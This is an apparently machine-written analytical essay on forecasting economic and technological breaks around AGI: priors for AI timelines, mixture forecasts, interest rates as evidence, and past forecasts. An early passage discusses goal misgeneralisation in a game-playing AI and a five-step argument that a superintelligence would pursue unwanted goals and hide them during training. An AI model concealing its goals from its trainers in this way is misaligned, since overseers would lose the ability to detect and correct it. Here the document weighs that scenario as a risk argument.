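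Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to move right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it. The reviewer who had scored Belrose and Pope's essay cited this as evidence that training can pick out the intended goal from astronomically many others. Byrnes replied that such a simple AI could not scheme. The fix also depended on the researchers knowing what had gone wrong, and therefore what to vary.

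Another participant counted only goals that fit the training data and that training was reasonably likely to produce, and thought the unwanted goals still vastly outnumbered the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why the same argument did not rule out things that already worked. For instance, AI assistants follow instructions in many languages, even though most of their instruction training was in English.

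Gyges objects to treating training as a random draw followed by a test. He compares the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare to have evolved. Evolution could modify existing proteins instead of finding each one from scratch. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so a small change to one can produce the other. Similarly, engineers start from human data and AIs they have already studied.

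A combination lock with a hundred dials of ten digits each has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so nobody could open it by guessing. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most a thousand tries. But if three of the dials are silent, he can set the other 97 correctly and still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing those three on his first try. Similarly, training can find very rare behaviour when each step towards it improves the score, but it gives no such guidance on anything the score does not measure.

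Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution as an analogy, but for almost the opposite purpose. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but produced people who invented contraception. Both analogies can be right, because selection found eyes that work, as Gyges says, and also produced minds that want something other than what it selected for. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this analogy without offering a theory that data could refute.

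*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to that critique, breaks the case for disaster into five steps: a superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will differ from what people want, it will hide them in training, it will act on them later, and the result will be bad. The response does not treat disagreement among worried researchers as strong evidence against the danger, but it expresses caution about giving disaster a high probability. If each step has a 90 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 59 percent. Ten steps at 90 percent would give 35 percent, so splitting the same argument into more steps means each step needs a higher probability to keep the overall figure the same.

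### When the forecaster doubts every count

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares each way of counting minds to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, although Africa is about 14 times larger, and a count of possible goals may distort the range of possible minds just as badly. A commenter replied that friendly minds would be rare under almost every way of counting. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", because it assumes that the ways of counting are about equally good.

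Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs again and again. This example weakens the argument that AIs that don't kill people are unlikely because they are rare among possible AIs. But nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that produces such AIs just as reliably, and the example doesn't show that it will be easy.

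The commenter largely accepted that training matters more than the count. Only as an illustration, the commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, then raised it to about 20 percent after training on human text and perhaps 50 percent after further training. The commenter wrote that others start at 50 percent and reach 99. The commenter's 50 percent depends almost entirely on judgments about training, so the tiny starting probability has little influence on it.

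The author went further and doubted that anyone should give a single probability. Uncertainty that people can't reduce to a number is usually called Knightian uncertainty. The commenter objected with a bet, offered to someone living in a separate reality that superintelligence can't affect. It pays them a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity in our reality and costs them one cent if it doesn't. The commenter argued that anyone would accept, and that they would reveal a probability by doing so.

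They reveal very little. The billion-dollar bet is worth taking if the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. A person with imprecise probabilities, who uses a range instead of a single number, can accept it without contradiction. If her range for survival runs from 10 to 90 percent, she should take it. She may still refuse to bet 100 dollars at even odds on either side, because the expected result runs from a loss of 80 dollars to a gain of 80. The author described being similarly unwilling to bet near even odds and more willing further away.

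This caution can cost her money. Suppose one person offers her a bet in which she wins 60 dollars if humanity survives and loses 50 if it doesn't, and another person offers the reverse. If she judges each bet separately by its worst expected result, she refuses both, although taking both would guarantee her 10 dollars.

It can also leave her without an answer. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units, and a safety measure that costs 5 would halve its probability. With a single probability, she should pay if it is above 10 percent. If her range runs from 1 to 50 percent, the measure's expected value runs from a loss of 4.5 units to a gain of 20. If she chooses an option only when it is better at every probability in the range, she can neither pay nor refuse. If she instead minimises her worst expected loss, she should pay, because paying cuts that loss from 50 units to 30. But if the top of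 her range were 9 percent, she should not pay under the same rule. She therefore has to defend the top of her range as carefully as she would a single probability.

Imprecise probabilities don't support Cowen's call to take the plunge either. If a forecaster gives disaster a wide range of probabilities, a worst-case rule favours caution, unless her range for disaster under the alternative reaches just as high.

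One advantage of a range is that she can see when her choice of base measure no longer matters. Suppose she can't decide whether 1 in 2 or 1 in 1,000 possible AIs is acceptable. If 1 in 10,000 bad AIs would pass the builders' tests, her probability that an AI that has passed is acceptable ranges from 91 to 99.99 percent. If 1 in 100 would pass, it ranges from 9 to 99 percent, so the base measure still matters a great deal. If every bad AI would pass, the range stays at 0.1 to 50 percent, as it was before the tests.

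## Combining the forecasts with and without a break

A forecaster who isn't sure whether a break is coming doesn't have to choose between a forecast that ignores it and one that takes it for granted. She can make both and combine them in a mixture forecast. Let w be the probability that the regime change has happened by the date she cares about, and x the quantity she wants to forecast. Then

p(x) = w × p(x | break) + (1 − w) × p(x | no break)

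where the vertical bar means "given". She first sets w, then forecasts x separately for each regime as if she knew that it held, and finally adds the two distributions together in proportion to their weights.

### Odds from elapsed time

The simplest way to set w uses only how long people have waited. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. His answer, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the trials she has seen. After n failures in a row, the next trial therefore has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding.

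To find the chance of a success somewhere in the next k trials, she multiplies the chances of failing each time:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The chance of at least one success is what remains, k/(n + k + 1).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. Researchers usually date the field of AI to 1956, so he counted 64 years of failure and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. If no system so far counts as AGI, there have now been 70 years of failure, which gives a 20/91, or 22 percent, chance of AGI in the next 20 years.

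In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument that gives almost the same figure. He reasoned that someone who comes across a thing at no special moment is equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is therefore a 50% chance that they are in the middle half of that lifetime, in which case the thing will last for another one-third to three times its present age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, so it had a 50% chance of lasting between about 3 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

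In general, something n years old has a k/(n + k) chance of ending within k years. If we apply this to the wait for AGI, taken as 70 years old, the chance that it ends within 20 years is 20/90, which also rounds to 22 percent. The 95 percent range for the remaining wait is from less than two years to about 2,700 years.

Gott's argument fails if the observer's moment is special. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced Davidson's work, pointed out that many more people care about AI timing near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially, the median one lives one doubling before AGI arrives. With a doubling every five years, the median wait is five years instead of 70. But someone in 1990 could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. The argument works for most people who ever use it only if their number keeps growing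 until AGI arrives.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson did not accept his own estimate of 20 percent, because the rule of succession also implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance of building it within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the unit of time and the start date. The chance for the first decade is 83 percent if each trial lasts two years and 99 percent if it lasts a month. Counting from the Industrial Revolution in 1800 gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while counting from 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a brain might use, gives 43 percent.

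He repaired the rule by choosing the chance of success on the first trial from experience with similar projects. If that chance is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's method stays the same, the formula becomes

k/(n + k + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He based this on four kinds of comparable project. One was ambitious technology that a scientific field was openly trying to build, and his 11 examples had taken a median of 75 years. He thought all four comparisons were fairly weak evidence, and that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

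With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. Adding the years since he wrote gives 20/389, or 5 percent, for the next 20 years, and his preferred range for N gives 2 to 11 percent. The start date now hardly matters, since moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the central estimate for 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Whether a trial lasts a month or a year doesn't matter either, provided that the forecaster fixes the chance of success over a period such as the first 20 years and calculates the first trial's chance from that.

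Davidson also counted trials by growth in the total work done by researchers and in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were rising fast, so he expected an unusually large number of trials in the years to 2036.

| What counts as a trial | N = 1,000 | N = 300 | N = 100 | N = 100, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
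| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The column headings give N for calendar years, and Davidson chose matching values for the other two rows. His final estimate was also a mixture, in which each row had an initial weight of 30 percent and the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI had the other 10. He then reduced the weight of any rule under which the failure to build AGI so far was surprising. The resulting probability of AGI was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other weights that he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

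He finds that with N at 300, the 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Because this lack of success is weak evidence, anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next few decades must have thought so before the research began.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the whole approach useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson had already tried to answer this objection by doing without trials. His formula is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, which a forecaster can judge directly. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early years, but within a few decades their results were within a factor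 of two of his formula's.

### When evidence should outweigh the prior

Suppose someone knows only that a woman has not given birth in the 266 days since a certain date. By the rule of succession, the chance that she gives birth in the next 14 days is 14/281, or about 5 percent. A midwife who knows that the woman conceived on that date will think a birth very likely. The midwife has no reason to average her estimate with the 5 percent, because she knows everything it was based on and much more.

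Davidson deliberately left out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are getting closer. In 2021 he thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. His formula also leaves out the progress since then, such as the rapid doubling of METR's time horizons.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The forecaster multiplies her prior odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming within 20 years to how likely it would be if AGI were not. A ratio of 20 raises a prior of 5 percent to 52 percent, and Laplace's 22 percent to 85 percent. A ratio of 3 raises them to 14 and 46 percent. The prior still matters in both cases, but a sufficiently large ratio would make it irrelevant.

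Most of the dispute is therefore about the ratio. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debated this with another forum writer, Abram, who gave about even odds to rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Abram first argued that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi replied that these models learn from text that people wrote, so if their ability were going to level off, it would do so at about human level. That makes steady progress up to that level nearly as likely on his view as on Abram's, so the ratio for this evidence is close to one.

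Abram accepted this but pointed out that AI companies had twice raised the limit by changing their training methods, first by having people rate the answers and then by rewarding reasoning that led to answers a computer could check. Tsvi still wanted to know why they should be expected to overcome the next obstacle too. For him, the real test was the ability to originate ideas, which he thought current models lacked. By that standard, a system that produced important new ideas in many fields would shift the odds much more than another rise in exam scores.

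### From AGI to a break

These methods give the odds of AGI, but w is the chance of a regime change in whatever the forecaster wants to predict. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, linked the two with a chain of claims. A is that people build a computer of at least human intelligence within 100 years, B is that such computers quickly make themselves far more intelligent, and C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A,

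P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put each of the first two factors anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the third from 0.2 to 0.9. Anything more extreme would imply an understanding of minds that nobody had. Multiplying the three gives a probability of a singularity between 0.2 percent and just over 70 percent. For more moderate views, he used 0.2 to 0.8 for the first two and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third, which gives roughly 1 to 50 percent. A range this wide is of little use for setting w, but Nielsen mainly wanted to show that dismissing the singularity takes a good argument.

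A reader asked why the same reasoning wouldn't give respectable odds to Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit. Nielsen replied that people know enough to rule the teapot out, because spacecraft builders control weight so tightly that someone would have noticed a teapot on one of the few missions to Saturn.

Another reader objected that anyone could add a step between B and C, such as whether the machines would care about the physical world at all. If each of the two resulting steps gets a probability of 0.2 to 0.9, the probability of getting from B to C ranges from 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen answered that the two new factors must multiply to the old one, so nothing changes. His algebra is right, but the reader was objecting to giving every step the same cautious range, which lowers the overall probability as steps are added, just as splitting the five-step case for disaster into ten steps did.

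A third reader noticed that the world might change enormously without B, because human-level software that people can copy at will might be enough. The chain therefore omits some routes to a break. A shorter chain is enough for forecasting growth. If the forecaster thinks AGI has a 52 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it does, a 75 percent chance of having changed the growth rate by then, w is 39 percent.

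### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster estimates how fast the world economy will grow in a particular year two decades from now. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance of no break, in which case she expects growth of 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. She gives a break the other 40 percent. Growth could then be very high, so she uses a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 20 percent and a mean of 30 percent.

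The mixture has a mean of 13.8 percent (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 30) and a median of about 3.9 percent. Neither figure is typical of either regime. Growth would be below 3.9 percent about four times in five without a break, and above it 97 percent of the time with one. The mean is the worse description, because growth has only about a 2 percent chance of falling within a percentage point of it.

Adding the usual margin of error doesn't help. The standard deviation of the mixture is 25 points, and "13.8 percent, give or take 25" would suggest a possible slump, though she thinks growth has less than one chance in a thousand of being negative. She would do better to report the 40 percent and describe each regime separately. If she has room for only a few numbers, the chances of passing certain levels are more useful, such as 31 percent for growth above 10 percent and 6 percent for growth above 50 percent.

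The mean and median also respond very differently to w.

| Chance of a break | Median growth | Mean growth | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 16% |
| 40% | 3.9% | 13.8% | 31% |
| 60% | 8.4% | 19.2% | 47% |

Two people who agree about everything except w can report almost the same median. If one sets w at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, both medians are a little over 3 percent growth, although the second person thinks very fast growth is four times as likely. The mean has the opposite fault of depending heavily on the most extreme outcomes. If the forecaster raises the mean of the break regime from 30 percent to 60 percent and leaves its median at 20 percent, the mixture's mean rises to 25.8 percent, while the mixture's median falls to 3.7 percent.

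She also has to weight the finished forecasts by their probabilities, not the figures that go into them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that growth will be exactly 3 percent a year for ten years, and a 40 percent chance that it will be exactly 20 percent. The average growth rate is 9.8 percent, which would multiply output by 2.5 over the decade. But output will grow either 1.3-fold or 6.2-fold, and the weighted average of those is 3.3. Similarly, a forecast of the economy's size in 20 years needs a separate branch for each year in which the break might come, because a break in year 2 leaves far more time for fast growth than one in year 19.

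### How econometricians handle breaks

Economists have long combined regimes in this way. In 1989 James Hamilton published a model in which the American economy switches between expansion and recession. He inferred the regime from output because it can't be observed directly. He estimated that an expansion had about a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession about a 75 percent chance.

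A simplified version with round numbers close to his shows how the inference works. Output grows by an average of 1.2 percent a quarter in an expansion and shrinks by an average of 0.4 percent in a recession, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points in both. A forecaster who is 95 percent sure that the economy is expanding puts the chance of a recession next quarter at 13 percent, so she forecasts average growth of about 1 percent. Then output falls by 1 percent. A fall of that size is 33 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so her probability of recession rises from 13 to 83 percent. Her next forecast changes without anyone rewriting the model.

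Michael Clements and David Hendry studied forecasts that fail because of a shift nobody had modelled. They found that the most damaging breaks are usually changes in the average level of a series, and that simple methods often recover from these faster than elaborate ones. Suppose growth has averaged 3 percent for 50 years and then moves permanently to 20 percent. Someone who forecasts the average of all past years will predict 3.3 percent after one year of the new regime and 5.8 percent after ten. Someone who predicts that each year will be like the last will be badly wrong once and then roughly right. But her forecasts are less accurate when there is no break. If growth varies randomly by 1 point a year, her typical error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1 for the long-run average.

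Even a quick recovery may be too slow after a technological singularity. Hanson's growth modes suggested an economy that doubles about every two weeks. At that rate, output would grow about 67-million-fold in the year a forecaster waited for her first annual figure.

Bayesian change-point detection makes the restart explicit. At each new observation, the forecaster compares the chance that the old regime produced it with the chance that a new one did. Suppose she expects a break in 1 percent of years. Under the old regime, growth averages 3 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and under a new regime she expects 10 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Growth of 6 percent raises her probability of a break to only 4 percent, but growth of 7 percent raises it to 60 percent, and 8 percent makes her almost certain. Once she accepts that a break has happened, she sets aside the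 old data, returns to her extremely wide prior for a new regime, and updates it only with what she has seen since the break.

All these methods have difficulty with that prior if nobody has ever observed the new regime. Hamilton could estimate growth in a recession because his data contained several recessions. Without them, he could not have estimated from the data how fast output shrinks, how long a recession lasts or how often one begins. The methods Clements and Hendry recommended need at least one observation from after the break. Change-point detection can begin without such data, but only because somebody has already specified the 10 and the 20. Those numbers have to come from outside the series, perhaps from a model of automation or from the size of earlier jumps between growth modes, and the forecast right after the break will be no better than those numbers. A forecaster can at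 least try several priors and see which of her decisions change.

### Reading the odds from interest rates

Investors can't wait for data from the new regime either, since anyone who lends money for 30 years is acting on some view of those years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using those views, as reflected in interest rates, to forecast transformative AI. It considers AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise in both cases. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth may raise them while the risk of extinction lowers them.

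Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. Rates were low at the time, and their original post, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), said this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it.

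Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He concluded that markets weren't confidently expecting growth of 30 percent a year any time soon, but said a rise to 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

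The arithmetic of combining the two forecasts supports this modest reading. Suppose that a 30-year real rate of 2 percent is normal, so that a bond paying 100 dollars in 30 years costs 55 dollars today. Now suppose investors see a 40 percent chance that the payment will be worthless to them by then, because they are dead or already have everything they want. They will pay 60 percent of the old price, or 33 dollars, which means an interest rate of 3.8 percent. At a 10 percent chance the rate would be only 2.4 percent, and at 90 percent it would be about 10 percent. If 2 percent really is normal, investors who gave such an outcome about a 20 percent chance would demand a rate of 2.75 percent. But many other things could explain the extra 0.75 points. Halperin himself attributed much of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation, and thought that borrowing to build data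 centres was probably adding to it.

The test works much better over short periods. A 40 percent chance of the same outcome within ten years would raise the ten-year rate from 2 percent to over 7. The test can therefore count against confident predictions of an imminent break, but it is little help in judging a 40 percent chance spread over three decades.

Even that assumes rates move in the direction Chow and colleagues expected. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly means more of what people already buy, they may well save less. But if it means a treatment for ageing that goes on sale in 2045, they might save more to afford it.

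In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Because households in the model differ, AI can enrich the owners of risky assets while other households, whose savings determine the price of safe bonds, expect to consume less. Those other households have good reason to save, however fast the whole economy is growing.

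Bond prices have moved that way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields on American government bonds fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

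If the standard model is right, an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI progress to do either. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's, a rise in saving by wealthy households, and the possibility that AI will make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. They write that they can't distinguish between these with their data. Björkegren (2025) reports in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can use and modify, and closed ones, so the combined effect of all releases may be smaller.

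Investors evidently pay attention to AI, but nobody can yet confidently convert a change in yields into a change in w. Until economists agree at least on the direction of that change, a forecaster should adjust her odds only a little in response to interest rates.

### The case for broad timelines

Given such weak evidence about w, some people who plan around AI have recently argued for "broad timelines", distributions over dates that run from a few years to many decades. Well-informed experts still disagree by decades after years of argument. Anyone who insists on a narrow range has to believe that nearly all the other experts are mistaken, even though they are presumably just as sure that she is wrong.

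Many of those experts hold broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI very soon. In 2026 his most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030 and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so a broad distribution need not have a late median.

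A forecaster can combine experts' forecasts the same way she combines regimes. Suppose she gives equal weight to two experts who use exponential distributions, one with a median of 5 years and the other with a median of 20. The mixture has a median of about 9 years, earlier than the average of the two medians, and an 80 percent range from about 1 year to 47. How wide her distribution should be depends on more than how much the experts disagree. Experts who read the same papers and talk to each other may share a mistake, which would make their combined range too narrow, while the range is too wide if one expert has better evidence than the rest.

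A broad distribution of arrival dates also doesn't justify picking the date one likes best, or waiting until the uncertainty is resolved. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within five years can still start a book that will take five years to have any effect. If the book is useless once such AI exists, its expected value falls by only a fifth.

Others accept the broad distribution but still concentrate on the early dates, because they think their work would matter more if AI arrived before many people had prepared for it. Suppose an hour of work is worth three times as much in that case. The early dates have only 20 percent of the probability, but they would account for (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or 43 percent, of the work's expected value.

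## How forecasts across expected breaks have fared

No technological singularity has happened, so nobody can score a forecast of what follows one. But people have made forecasts just before smaller breaks, and since 2020 they have made many precise ones about AI. Forecasts of when a break will come and forecasts of what follows need separate scores, because someone can get the date right and what follows wrong.

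### Malthus and Keynes

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while the food supply could at best grow by a fixed amount in each such period. Starting from 7 million people in Britain, he calculated that unchecked growth would lead to 112 million after a century, with food for only 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and late marriage to prevent this shortfall by holding the population down to what the land could feed, with most people staying close to subsistence.

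Malthus's model described earlier centuries well. English wages rose after the Black Death killed a third or more of the population, and fell again as numbers recovered. But the model stopped working just as he published it. Between 1801 and 1901 Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million to 37 million, while real wages at least doubled. Industry raised output, the country came to import most of its wheat, and from the 1870s couples had fewer children. Malthus's figure of 35 million, taken as a population forecast, would have been nearly right, though partly by luck, because his starting figure was too low. A wage forecast from the same model would have been badly wrong, because the link between population and wages had changed, which forecasters could not have predicted from the model's good fit to earlier centuries.

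In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. He expected that people would no longer struggle for subsistence and might work 15 hours a week. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now between four and six times its 1930 level, but full-time employees in both countries still work around 40 hours a week.

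Keynes's income forecast required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year, an ordinary rate for an industrial economy. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. Both assumptions failed, but the process that raised output continued. His forecast of a 15-hour working week depended on what people would choose once they were several times richer, which nobody had seen. It also required hours to fall faster than the existing trend, since the American working week had fallen from roughly 60 hours in 1870 to 48 in 1930, and at that pace it would reach 28 in 2030. Keynes reasoned that people would eventually have enough, though he recognised that the wish to be better off than others might have no limit.

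Keynes's success with income is good evidence that a steady growth rate can last through a depression and a world war. But the growth rate didn't change, so his success is weak evidence that anyone can forecast income across such a change. Both cases are famous, so they can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

### Vinge's window and his symptoms

Vinge gave a window of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. It did not arrive before 2005, and as of November 2026, about four years of the window remain.

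Suppose someone in 1993 had given superintelligence a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2005, a 90 percent chance spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and a 5 percent chance of arriving later. If it has not arrived by the end of 2026, 81 percent of her probability was on years that have already passed. Of what remains, about 14 points fall before the end of 2030 and 5 points after, so she should still give it a 73 percent chance of arriving by then. A colleague whose forecast looked similar in 1993, but who had put 75 percent on the same window and 20 percent on later years, should give it a 37 percent chance, because most of her remaining probability falls after 2030.

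Vinge listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, in which four METR researchers concluded that AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Designing AI systems is highly skilled work, so this fits Vinge's description closely. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

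The signs are weaker elsewhere. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to others. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19 percent, but still found no widespread displacement. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. In the United States, wages in the most exposed sectors have not fallen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to one year's experience make up 7 percent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15 percent in 2023. Some of the forecasters surveyed attributed the low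 figure to AI, and others to the wider economy.

Vinge also expected that predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true. They haven't yet. In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one, about the same share as ten years earlier.

His third symptom, that ideas would spread faster and radical ones would soon become commonplace, is harder to check because he gave no way to measure it. The intelligence explosion might be an example, since Mother Jones, a general-interest magazine, now reports that prominent researchers expect one in 2027. But this coverage came some sixty years after Good published the idea in 1965, and the magazine still treats the most alarming versions as outliers.

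Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, people should see computer hardware level off in the early 2000s. Ordinary processors' clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, because faster chips ran too hot. But manufacturers kept putting more transistors on each chip and running more processors side by side, so the computing power available for AI continued to grow.

Someone who expected AI to be an important but ordinary technology would also have predicted more automation of skilled work, so seeing it should raise the odds of a singularity only a little. Lasting mass unemployment would be much stronger evidence that the economy had changed, but it has not appeared.

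### Which part of Bio Anchors failed

The forecast that Yudkowsky attacked in his Humbali dialogue is easier to examine because Ajeya Cotra published each step of it. Her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. She then estimated how quickly developers' effective computing power was growing, meaning the computing they could afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052.

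Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reviews the Bio Anchors report using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, had expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of chips. Their largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3-fold a year and which actually grew about threefold.

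Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one. She relied mostly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't yet work on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the possible improvements.

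In a simplified calculation, increasing effective computing power a trillionfold takes about 22 years if it grows 3.6-fold a year. Correcting only the figure for algorithms cuts that to 13 years, and correcting all the figures cuts it to 12. Cotra's own date was later partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

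Cotra's choice of biological comparisons, which attracted much of the criticism, mattered far less. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest comparisons largely cancelled out, so using only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as the present median. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. A wide range for the input Cotra knew least about would have given early dates more weight.

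Yudkowsky argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method has appeared, but faster progress with existing methods has moved most forecasts earlier, as he expected.

Nobody can yet score the Bio Anchors forecast of 2052 because AGI has not arrived. Alexander calls that date too late because most current forecasts are earlier, but those could also be wrong. Bio Anchors most clearly got wrong the growth rate of effective computing power, which people have now measured.

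### What the panels expected

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions about world affairs. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

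| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so this record is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

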